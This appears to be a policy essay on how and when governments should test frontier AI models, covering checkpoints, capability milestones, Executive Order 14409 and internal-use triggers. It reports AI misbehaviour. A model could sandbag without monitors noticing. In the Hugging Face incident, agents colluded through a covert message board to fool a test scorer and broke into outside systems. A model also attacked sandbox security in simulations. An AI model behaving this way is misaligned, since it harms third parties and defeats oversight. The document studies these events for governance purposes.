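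OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests each time effective compute doubled. The company's current policy for complying with California and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no such rule. Under this policy, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. In both cases, the company largely controls the timing.

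### What tests of unfinished models have shown

UK AISI has published one of the clearest comparisons between versions of the same model. It published its test findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026, then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two versions on two simulated company networks that nobody defends. The model starts with some access and has to carry out a multi-step attack.

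The newer checkpoint completed the first test, a 32-step network attack called The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so AISI would have underestimated Mythos if it had tested only the first version it received. AISI concluded that its view of the frontier can change when it tests a later version of a model, even without a new release.

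Ten attempts are enough to show that the newer checkpoint can complete the attack, but not how reliably. Three successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI also doesn't describe how the two versions' training differed, so the results can't show whether more computing, different data or something else caused the difference in results.

Developers can make finer comparisons because they have every checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests on several versions from across training and on the final release candidate. Some versions had full safety training, while others were "helpful-only". Developers can compare early versions with late ones to see what training has added, and a helpful-only version with a safety-trained one from about the same time to see how much ability the safety training hides.

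A company can act on a test result before it launches a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber ability. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

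In a later test, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

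The first warning therefore took days, and a firm answer took more than three weeks. OpenAI launched Astra on September 3. A government test in the two weeks before launch would have come too late to affect how staff used the model in early August, when the company first realized how capable it might be.

### Abilities that arrive after the checkpoint

The main weakness of a checkpoint test is that the finished model may be much more capable. If later improvements raise capability as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, the range given earlier, the 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP checkpoint tested without them might be only as capable as a finished model trained with 2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

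A model can do more without further training if testers let it work longer. AISI limits each attempt at its main set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million on the simulated networks, and believes performance would still improve beyond that. Six tasks in the main set would take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the 2.5-million-token limit, but solved the sixth every time only when AISI removed the limit. A tester who used only the lower limit would have underestimated how reliably the model could solve the sixth task.

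In July 2026 the institute warned developers and policymakers that low-budget tests could lead them to underestimate cyber risks, and added that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A rule that requires a test but doesn't specify how much computing to use therefore leaves out an important detail.

Developers can also miss abilities through simple omissions. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, though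 the models were so far below the dangerous levels that better testing was unlikely to have changed the outcome. That defense was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens as models approach those levels.

Post-training can also make a model look less capable by teaching it to refuse requests. OpenAI reports that, in its tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers therefore need a helpful-only version, one not trained to refuse, at every checkpoint, including the last.

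The usual approach is to give each checkpoint some quick post-training and treat the result as a minimum for the finished model's capabilities. OpenAI says it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how much more capable the finished model will be.

### Forecasting from earlier results

A developer can try to predict the rest. Pre-training loss is the easiest to forecast, but it doesn't include what reinforcement learning adds.

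In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the chance that the model would reach the next danger level. But in its October 2024 review, Anthropic said that its techniques did not let it confidently predict how much more training a model needed to reach a dangerous level. It relied on rough estimates instead. Its 2025 policy asked for informal forecasts of how much test scores would improve before the next full assessment.

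Such estimates can change quickly. UK AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so a forecast based on the earlier estimate would have predicted less than half as much progress as one based on the later estimate.

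Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any single earlier model, and leaving one out moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range was of little use in anticipating the next two models' results. AISI describes its curve as a summary of past results, not a prediction, and it had only a few models and very few long tasks to work with.

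Forecasts within a single run should be more accurate than forecasts across runs, since the data and methods change less. They are probably least reliable for predicting whether a model will acquire a specific dangerous skill in post-training, which is what matters most to a government. It would be useful for the developer to record a forecast at each checkpoint and compare it with the next result. A much better result than expected would be a good reason to test again sooner.

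### Setting the safety margin

To cover later gains, a margin must be at least the growth between tests, multiplied by the growth during a test, multiplied by the factor that later improvements add beyond what the testers elicited. Anthropic's sixfold margin corresponds to fourfold growth between tests, 1.5-fold growth during a test, and no later gains.

A larger margin gives an earlier warning. To estimate roughly how much earlier, suppose effective compute at the frontier grows ninefold a year, with a factor of three from chips and spending and another factor of three from better algorithms. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses the same numbers as an illustration.

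| Later gains that the test misses | Margin needed | How long before the dangerous level the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6-fold | About 10 months |
| 5-fold | 30-fold | About 19 months |
| 30-fold | 180-fold | About 28 months |

A 180-fold margin would be very hard to work with, because for more than two years every leading model would set off the alarm without being dangerous. The developer would either spend heavily on safeguards it didn't yet need or stop taking the alarm seriously. Better elicitation is the most useful way to reduce the margin, because it shrinks the largest number in the calculation. Testing at every doubling would also help, cutting the 30-fold margin to 15-fold.

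However, testing more often makes a false alarm more likely. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a company tested four checkpoints for three separate dangers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 46%, assuming the errors were unrelated.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a test raises an alarm. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the required security was not in place, the company had to pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was too cautious, the company would write a new one and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next danger level, training could not resume until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

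Companies have since moved toward a margin based on the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a danger level unless the company could show otherwise. If a model was only just below a level, the official in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. In August it acted on a danger it could not rule out, and a few weeks later it confirmed the danger.

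Showing that a model is below a capability threshold becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its most capable new models. If the concern was mistaken, the company would have spent some staff time unnecessarily, which is much easier to accept than halting a training run unnecessarily. A government could likewise set a wide safety margin for requiring a more thorough test and a narrower one for stopping training.

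### Recognition, theft and delay

A model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found that when testers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its visible reasoning. These results show what the model can do under instruction, and are not evidence that it hid abilities on its own.

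Testing a series of checkpoints offers some protection against a model hiding its abilities. Early versions are less likely to recognize a test, and ability should not normally fall as training continues, so an unexplained drop between two helpful-only versions would be suspicious. This would not work if the model had started hiding an ability before anyone first measured it.

Anthropic looked directly for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having a model review 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, doubts that a model hiding its abilities would keep admitting it in its visible reasoning. This check takes little effort and may catch a model that reveals sandbagging in its reasoning, but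 it would be weak evidence about a model that can control its reasoning as well as Astra can.

Security is a more practical objection, because giving outsiders access to an unreleased model creates more ways to steal it. But testers can work at the company or through a restricted connection, without taking the weights away. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and limits how fast authorized staff can query them. It also said in August that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier tests of Astra. However, a company may be able to watch tests run on its own machines, so the EU's rules let the Commission require a developer to switch off some logging.

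The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In one of the break-ins mentioned earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing more checkpoints means running more tests like this, sometimes on models whose safety training is unfinished or was deliberately left out. A rule that requires these tests should also require proper isolation.

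Developers are likely to object most to delay, but the length of the delay depends on whether the run has to stop for testing. If each of the four tests in the 10^27 run used 1% of the compute spent up to that point, the tests would add less than 1% to the run's total compute. Stopping for a month at each test would more than double the length of the run. Running quick tests on a copy of the model, and pausing only after a worrying result, would avoid most of that delay.

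OpenAI's recent pauses give some idea of how much delay a company can absorb. OpenAI says it stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also delayed a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra until August 28, but still launched Astra in early September. According to its global affairs chief in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company now requires a set of alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, before staff can use Astra more widely.

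Those pauses were unscheduled and followed an accident. Regular tests would also take up skilled staff time, and governments have far fewer testers than the companies do. The most workable division of labor is probably for developers to run automated tests at every fourfold increase and send the results to the government immediately. Government testers could then examine the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, the version after post-training, and any other version with a surprising score.

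## Capability milestones as triggers

A capability milestone is a stated level of dangerous or strategically important ability that calls for further safeguards or testing once a model reaches it. A checkpoint's test score triggers no duty until somebody has decided which score is worrying, and a milestone records that decision. Developers still set most milestones themselves. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies linking milestones to safeguards, and then judge whether their own models have reached one. In June 2026 the US government ordered a milestone of its own, for hacking ability.

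### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework starts with a threat, such as a small criminal group using a model to break into the control systems of water plants. The company then sets a milestone, which is what a model would have to do for the threat to become real. In this example, it might be carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help. The company also chooses an easier test as an early warning, such as an attack on an undefended simulated network. The framework also sets out how the company will respond as a model approaches or reaches the milestone. The company might guard the weights more closely, add filters or delay the launch.

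A capability trigger in a company's safety policy is a conditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains the original purpose. If a company has said that training a model with a certain ability is unsafe until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections in time. Before the 2026 revisions, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

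Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates milestones from alerts most clearly. Below each of its main milestones, called critical capability levels, the company sets an alert threshold, which should trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then estimate how close the model is and write a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level, the company can choose to just move the alert threshold so that it triggers later.

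In OpenAI's early tests, a low score can help rule out a capability milestone, while a high score only prompts a closer look by human experts and outside evaluators. The company then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. This is reasonable because a quick test only roughly approximates a real attack, but it also means that no particular score obliges the company to do anything further.

### The current milestones

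The three leading American developers each have milestones for biology, cyber attack and automated AI research, though not always in the same document.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred top specialists to create and use a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 | The model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | The model could let groups with low to medium resources carry out attacks that cause severe harm |
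| Cyber attack | No milestone in the main policy; a separate compliance framework sorts models into tiers | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks | The model could help attackers enough to cause severe harm |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring | The model could substantially speed up or automate AI development |

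In the table's biology row, Anthropic's milestone concerns new weapons and well-funded teams, while OpenAI's concerns known threats and beginners. Each company also has a milestone close to the other's, so the difference between them is smaller than it appears in the table. But a government that told companies only to report "the biology milestone" would receive reports about quite different abilities.

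OpenAI's entry for AI research is approximate because its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no separate research milestone and treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber ability under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic has tried hardest to put a number on automated research. Its milestone is a doubling of the rate of progress, which means two years' gain in one, so effective compute that normally grew ninefold a year would grow 81-fold. Anthropic compares the new rate both with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. The milestone can also be met if the company expects such a doubling but hasn't yet observed it. This matters because a company that needed six months of data to confirm the doubling would by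 then have made a ninefold gain, which is a normal year's progress.

### What recent revisions tightened and loosened

Anthropic loosened its policy most in the February 2026 rewrite. Under the earlier version, it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and promises to meet them on its own only in limited cases. For example, it will delay development as needed if it has or is about to have a model past the research milestone and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

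The rewrite also removed a milestone that gave earlier warning. Anthropic's 2025 policy had set it at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company said it was finding it hard to rule out that this milestone had been reached. Two weeks later, the new policy kept only the much higher milestone. However, the old milestone required Anthropic to explain how it was handling the risk of misaligned models, which its regular Risk Reports must now cover anyway. Anthropic also acknowledges in the current policy that earlier or more easily measured research milestones may be sensible.

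In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the research milestone again. It won't count a doubling if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut a laboratory's yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain would take two years at the slower rate. Anthropic would still not count this as meeting the milestone, because it wants to identify the start of runaway acceleration. A government would probably want to know about that laboratory anyway, since half of its progress would depend on AI systems.

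Other changes at Anthropic went the opposite way. The company now looks for outside reviewers to publish comments on its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Unless the Trust demands one, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the research milestone and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

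Google mostly tightened its framework in April 2026. It added "tracked" capability levels, which require some safeguards earlier because they concern significant rather than severe harm. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes both changes but finds the new levels vague. The framework doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. One tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The commentary points out that Google doesn't say which tests would settle this.

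Google's framework also ties its full assessment to the first external deployment. After each post-training run, staff check whether the model's abilities have grown enough to need another full assessment. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, but its safeguards for automated research also apply to high-risk internal use.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two policies, one to comply with the law and one that is voluntary. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it said that California's law keeps companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. The announcement lists cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control as the framework's subjects, but not automated research. The automated research milestone is in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can rewrite with its board's agreement.

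### Turning a private milestone into a public trigger

The lightest approach would leave the milestones as they are and require companies to tell the government when a model reaches one. None of the American laws described earlier requires a report for this reason by itself. The EU came close. Article 52, read literally, would require notice of any model that matches the best models, but the Commission has limited the duty to models that meet a compute threshold.

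The wording of such a duty would affect how early the government was warned. OpenAI at first only suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and confirmed it in the last days before launch. A duty to report a milestone that a model "has reached" might have given the government two days' warning before launch, while a duty to report one that the company "cannot rule out" would have given it 27. The earlier notice would have arrived while OpenAI was still deciding how its own staff could use the model.

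Companies could also report that a milestone is approaching. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, with a section for estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers. Companies could send those estimates to a regulator and update them whenever a test result changed them. The estimates would often be wrong, given how poorly forecasts of cyber ability have done, but a change from two years away to six months would still be worth an official's attention.

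A firmer approach is to agree on precursor abilities, which a model would normally acquire before it becomes dangerous. When a model reached one, its developer would notify the government, and when it reached the higher, dangerous level, the government would test it. Companies have already written most of the necessary wording, as this illustration shows.

| Danger | Precursor that calls for notice | Level that calls for government testing |
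|---|---|---|
| Biology | Helping a person with basic training make a known agent | Helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one |
| Cyber attack | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help |
| AI research | Doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Replacing a company's entire research staff |
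| Evading control | Reliably evading several methods of detection | Acting so stealthily that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from control |

The biology, cyber and control rows come from OpenAI's second and third tiers. The research row pairs Anthropic's abandoned milestone with its current one.

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's modest ability to survive and copy itself as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this level of ability did not justify them, but kept it as a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. A precursor is probably best used this way, because a level low enough to give early warning will usually be too low to justify an expensive response.

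A precursor gives no warning if the more dangerous ability arrives first. A specialized biology model like MegaSyn might design new toxins while being useless to a beginner who needs laboratory advice. A precursor can also become outdated. Astra has already reached OpenAI's top cyber level, so officials would learn little about OpenAI from notice that a model had reached the level below. Such notice could still help them find a less prominent laboratory that was catching up.

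A government could instead set the level itself, so that every company would face the same milestone and none could move it. But such a milestone is hard to define. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the leading developers' industry body, describes both setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging, although all the Forum's members have had to do it.

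### How Executive Order 14409 sets a level

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber ability.
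2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

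Participation is voluntary for developers, and a company that never asks breaks no rule. The order states that it does not authorize any compulsory license or approval for developing or releasing a model.

The milestone in the order determines which models the government examines, but the planned release determines when. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for one full assessment, so 30 days is enough for one careful round of tests but leaves little time to act on the results. However, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A company that gave partners the model a month before the public launch would give the government access up to two months before the public got it.

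Classifying the tests lets the NSA use attack methods and software flaws that it would never publish, and it prevents developers from training their models on the questions. But it also means that a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves that choice to the agencies.

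The order's tests also cover only cyber ability. A model that could design a pathogen or run a laboratory's research by itself would not be tested unless it was also good at hacking. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a broader role for the government, in which a stronger CAISI would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems). A public measure of self-improvement would be the natural basis for a research milestone that did not depend on each company's own definition.

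### What is known of the August framework

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete, but it has kept the text private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report results.

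Most other known details come from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, employees would have limited access to it, and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

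Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, although the order's phrase "under development" allowed much earlier testing. They may have wanted to avoid spending scarce time on versions that would soon be out of date. But a company that followed this advice with a model like Astra would have been using it internally for weeks before the NSA saw it.

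The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these are still less capable than the best closed American models. That gap is the best argument for leaving them out. The government can also download and test a published model without anyone's permission. But the case for testing before publication is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't recall it or add safeguards to copies that other people hold.

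Chinese developers are effectively outside the framework too. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That is a real incentive for a company that sells to federal agencies or fears stricter rules, but a much weaker one for a laboratory with no products and no government contracts.

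Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the rest of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10. A small developer could therefore build a covered model without knowing that the government would like to see it.

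### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's security center or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

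Many regulators both write and apply a standard, but a company can normally read the standard and appeal if it thinks the regulator has misapplied it. This threshold is classified, and by its terms the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. In practice, a company that disagreed with the NSA could stop cooperating.

Setting a threshold too high would do more harm than setting it too low, because dangerous models would pass without review and nobody outside government could see why. If it were too low, the developer would lose at most 30 days. An independent assessor would therefore help mainly by catching thresholds that are too high. The research centers are less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. Adding an assessor with a different sponsor, such as a Department of Energy laboratory, would be a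 better check if its staff could see the classified tests.

### A milestone cannot start the testing

A capability milestone can't be the only trigger for testing, because nobody knows a model has reached it until somebody tests the model. The executive order has this problem. The NSA needs evidence of what a model can do before it can designate the model, and the framework gets that evidence from developers who volunteer. A model that nobody submits has no score on the NSA's tests, even if it would have done well.

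Making the duty compulsory would not solve this by itself. Suppose two laboratories train equally capable models. One spends a month on good elicitation, finds that its model has reached the cyber milestone, and must notify the government. The other runs a cheap multiple-choice test, finds nothing alarming, and so has no duty to notify. The law would then reward the company that tested less carefully. UK AISI's warning about low-budget tests suggests that this could happen even without bad intentions.

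The remedy is to trigger testing with something that is known without a test, and to use the capability milestone to decide what happens next. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, proposes almost exactly this. A developer would be covered if its models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and it either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would have to test for biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control and automated research. A laboratory with no revenue could still qualify through its spending, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would stay in the lowest tier.

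A compute threshold used as a first filter still misses dangerous models that fall below it. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train. That threshold would have the same problem, since a model has to be tested to find out whether it crosses the threshold. Deciding which models to test would have to rely on quick screening of smaller models or on some sign that a particular one deserved attention.

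Testing on a fixed schedule would cover part of this gap. A law could require each large laboratory to test its most capable model every six months, whatever the model's size and even if the laboratory had trained nothing new. Six months is fairly long in a fast-moving field, however. UK AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4-fold between tests held every six months, and about 1.6-fold between tests held every three.

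Events can also trigger testing. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were evidence of cyber ability that did not come from a benchmark. Under Google's framework, staff can judge the research milestones partly by how much AI is speeding up the company's own work. A regulator could ask for the company's figures on this without having to design a test.

The combined rule also needs to deal with poor or missing tests. The simplest way is to treat a milestone as reached unless the company can show otherwise, a burden of proof that developers have already adopted for themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had decided whether the model needed them, explaining that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. If a law used the same default, a company that skipped the hard tests would face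 more duties instead of fewer.

### How far to trust the developer's judgment

The argument for using milestones despite these difficulties is that they describe the danger itself. Anthropic has said that some of its models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, which suggests that a single compute threshold is a poor guide to capability. A finding that a model can help a beginner make a pathogen applies however the developer trained it. Officials can also use that finding to decide which experts to send and which safeguards to ask about. Milestones also allow officials to leave a very large but unremarkable model alone.

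Those benefits depend on an honest and competent finding, and developers have a lot of discretion over it. They choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into them and interpret the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google may consider whether competitors' models are just as capable and less well protected, and if so, it can regard its own contribution to the risk as small. This reasoning would make a poor public trigger, though it may be sensible for a single launch, because every company could cite the others' models.

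The definitions also change. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy, rewording the research milestone twice and the one for new biological weapons once. It explained each change, and said the research milestone had "proven difficult to operationalize". There is no sign that it made the changes to avoid a particular finding. But if a law referred to a company's own milestone, the law's meaning would change whenever the company revised that milestone. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to report against the version in force when training began, or by writing the definition itself.

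Outside checks on these judgments are still weak. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't explain when that would happen, what information the experts would get, or who can block a launch if internal teams disagree.

Anthropic sets more specific terms for its outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and who see a Risk Report with almost nothing removed. The policy guarantees them the report and some answers to their questions, but not access to the models. Anthropic's proposals to governments would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

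Reviewers will also have a harder job as models improve. In its policy, Anthropic expects that a company can at first rely mostly on what its models can't do to argue that they won't commit serious sabotage. Later, the company will probably also need evidence about how the models behave and how well it restricts and monitors them. Officials can use a milestone to tell when this added evidence is due, but they would need more than a capability score to judge the new argument.

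Anthropic's policy also allows public reports to omit information important to judging the risk, so an official who read only the published version might be too confident. A company's statement that its model has or hasn't reached a milestone is therefore of little use to a government without the test results, a description of the elicitation and the evidence against the conclusion. Requiring these with every notice would create little extra work for the company, because a competent assessment produces them anyway. It would also let officials compare laboratories that drew different conclusions from similar scores.

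## First internal use and regular intervals as triggers

First internal use and fixed dates can start the testing needed to determine whether a model has reached a capability milestone, because neither trigger itself depends on test results. The company knows when it gives its staff access to a new model, and both the company and the government know when a fixed date arrives.

### What counts as first use

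Engineers run a model from its earliest checkpoints to see whether training is working. If that counted as first internal use, it would trigger government testing within days of the start of pre-training, when there is little to test. A law has to name a later event, and there are four main candidates.

The table applies them to the 100-day run described earlier, with launch on day 190. The dates of use are invented but plausible. In the last column, testers are assumed to get a usable version on day 100, need 30 days, and have to finish before the event can happen.

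| Event | Day | Time before launch | Delay caused by testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small research team gets access | 105 | 85 days | 25 days |
| The model gets permission to act on company systems, for example by editing code or starting jobs | 115 | 75 days | 15 days |
| Staff use the model to help build the next one | 130 | 60 days | None |
| Most staff get access | 150 | 40 days | None |

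Access by a small team gives the most warning, but a law would have to define how small a team counts. If the threshold were 20 people, a company could give 19 people a model with very wide permissions without triggering a test. Broad access is the easiest event to verify, because hundreds of employees would know about it, but it comes late. A 30-day test that began on day 150 would end ten days before launch.

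Giving a model permission to act is the trigger closest to the danger, because one agent that can start jobs on the training cluster can do more damage than a thousand employees asking a chatbot questions. Permissions also leave dated records. Use in building the next model matters most to people worried about runaway progress, but it is the hardest event to assign a date to, since a model's code and suggestions enter other projects gradually.

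A sensible rule could combine these events. The company would notify the government when a small team got access, and testing would have to finish before the model could act on company systems or most staff could use it. A large increase in permissions would count as a new first use.

### The Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the cyber test mentioned earlier, and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for another way to pass found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service.

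About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of fooling the test's automatic scorer. By July 11 this had grown into an attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 agents, even though agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

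The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has launched. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the main model was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A duty tied to launch would never have applied to that model.

Testing Sol as customers get it would probably not have revealed the danger either. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. When the company later simulated the test without those safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra, which had no part in the incident, never did.

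Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and that staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

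METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, which were too many and too long to read unaided, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they say are often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents from training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it flagged any removal important to its conclusions.

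The break-in shows that a model can do real harm before launch, but most definitions of first internal use would not have covered it. The agents were taking a test, not working for staff or building another model, and they had no permission to go where they went. Only a definition based on access by a small research team would have applied early enough, and only if running an evaluation counted as use. Even then, a law cannot require a test before the first test, though it can require the company to isolate the model properly before running one.

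### Failures that appear only in real work

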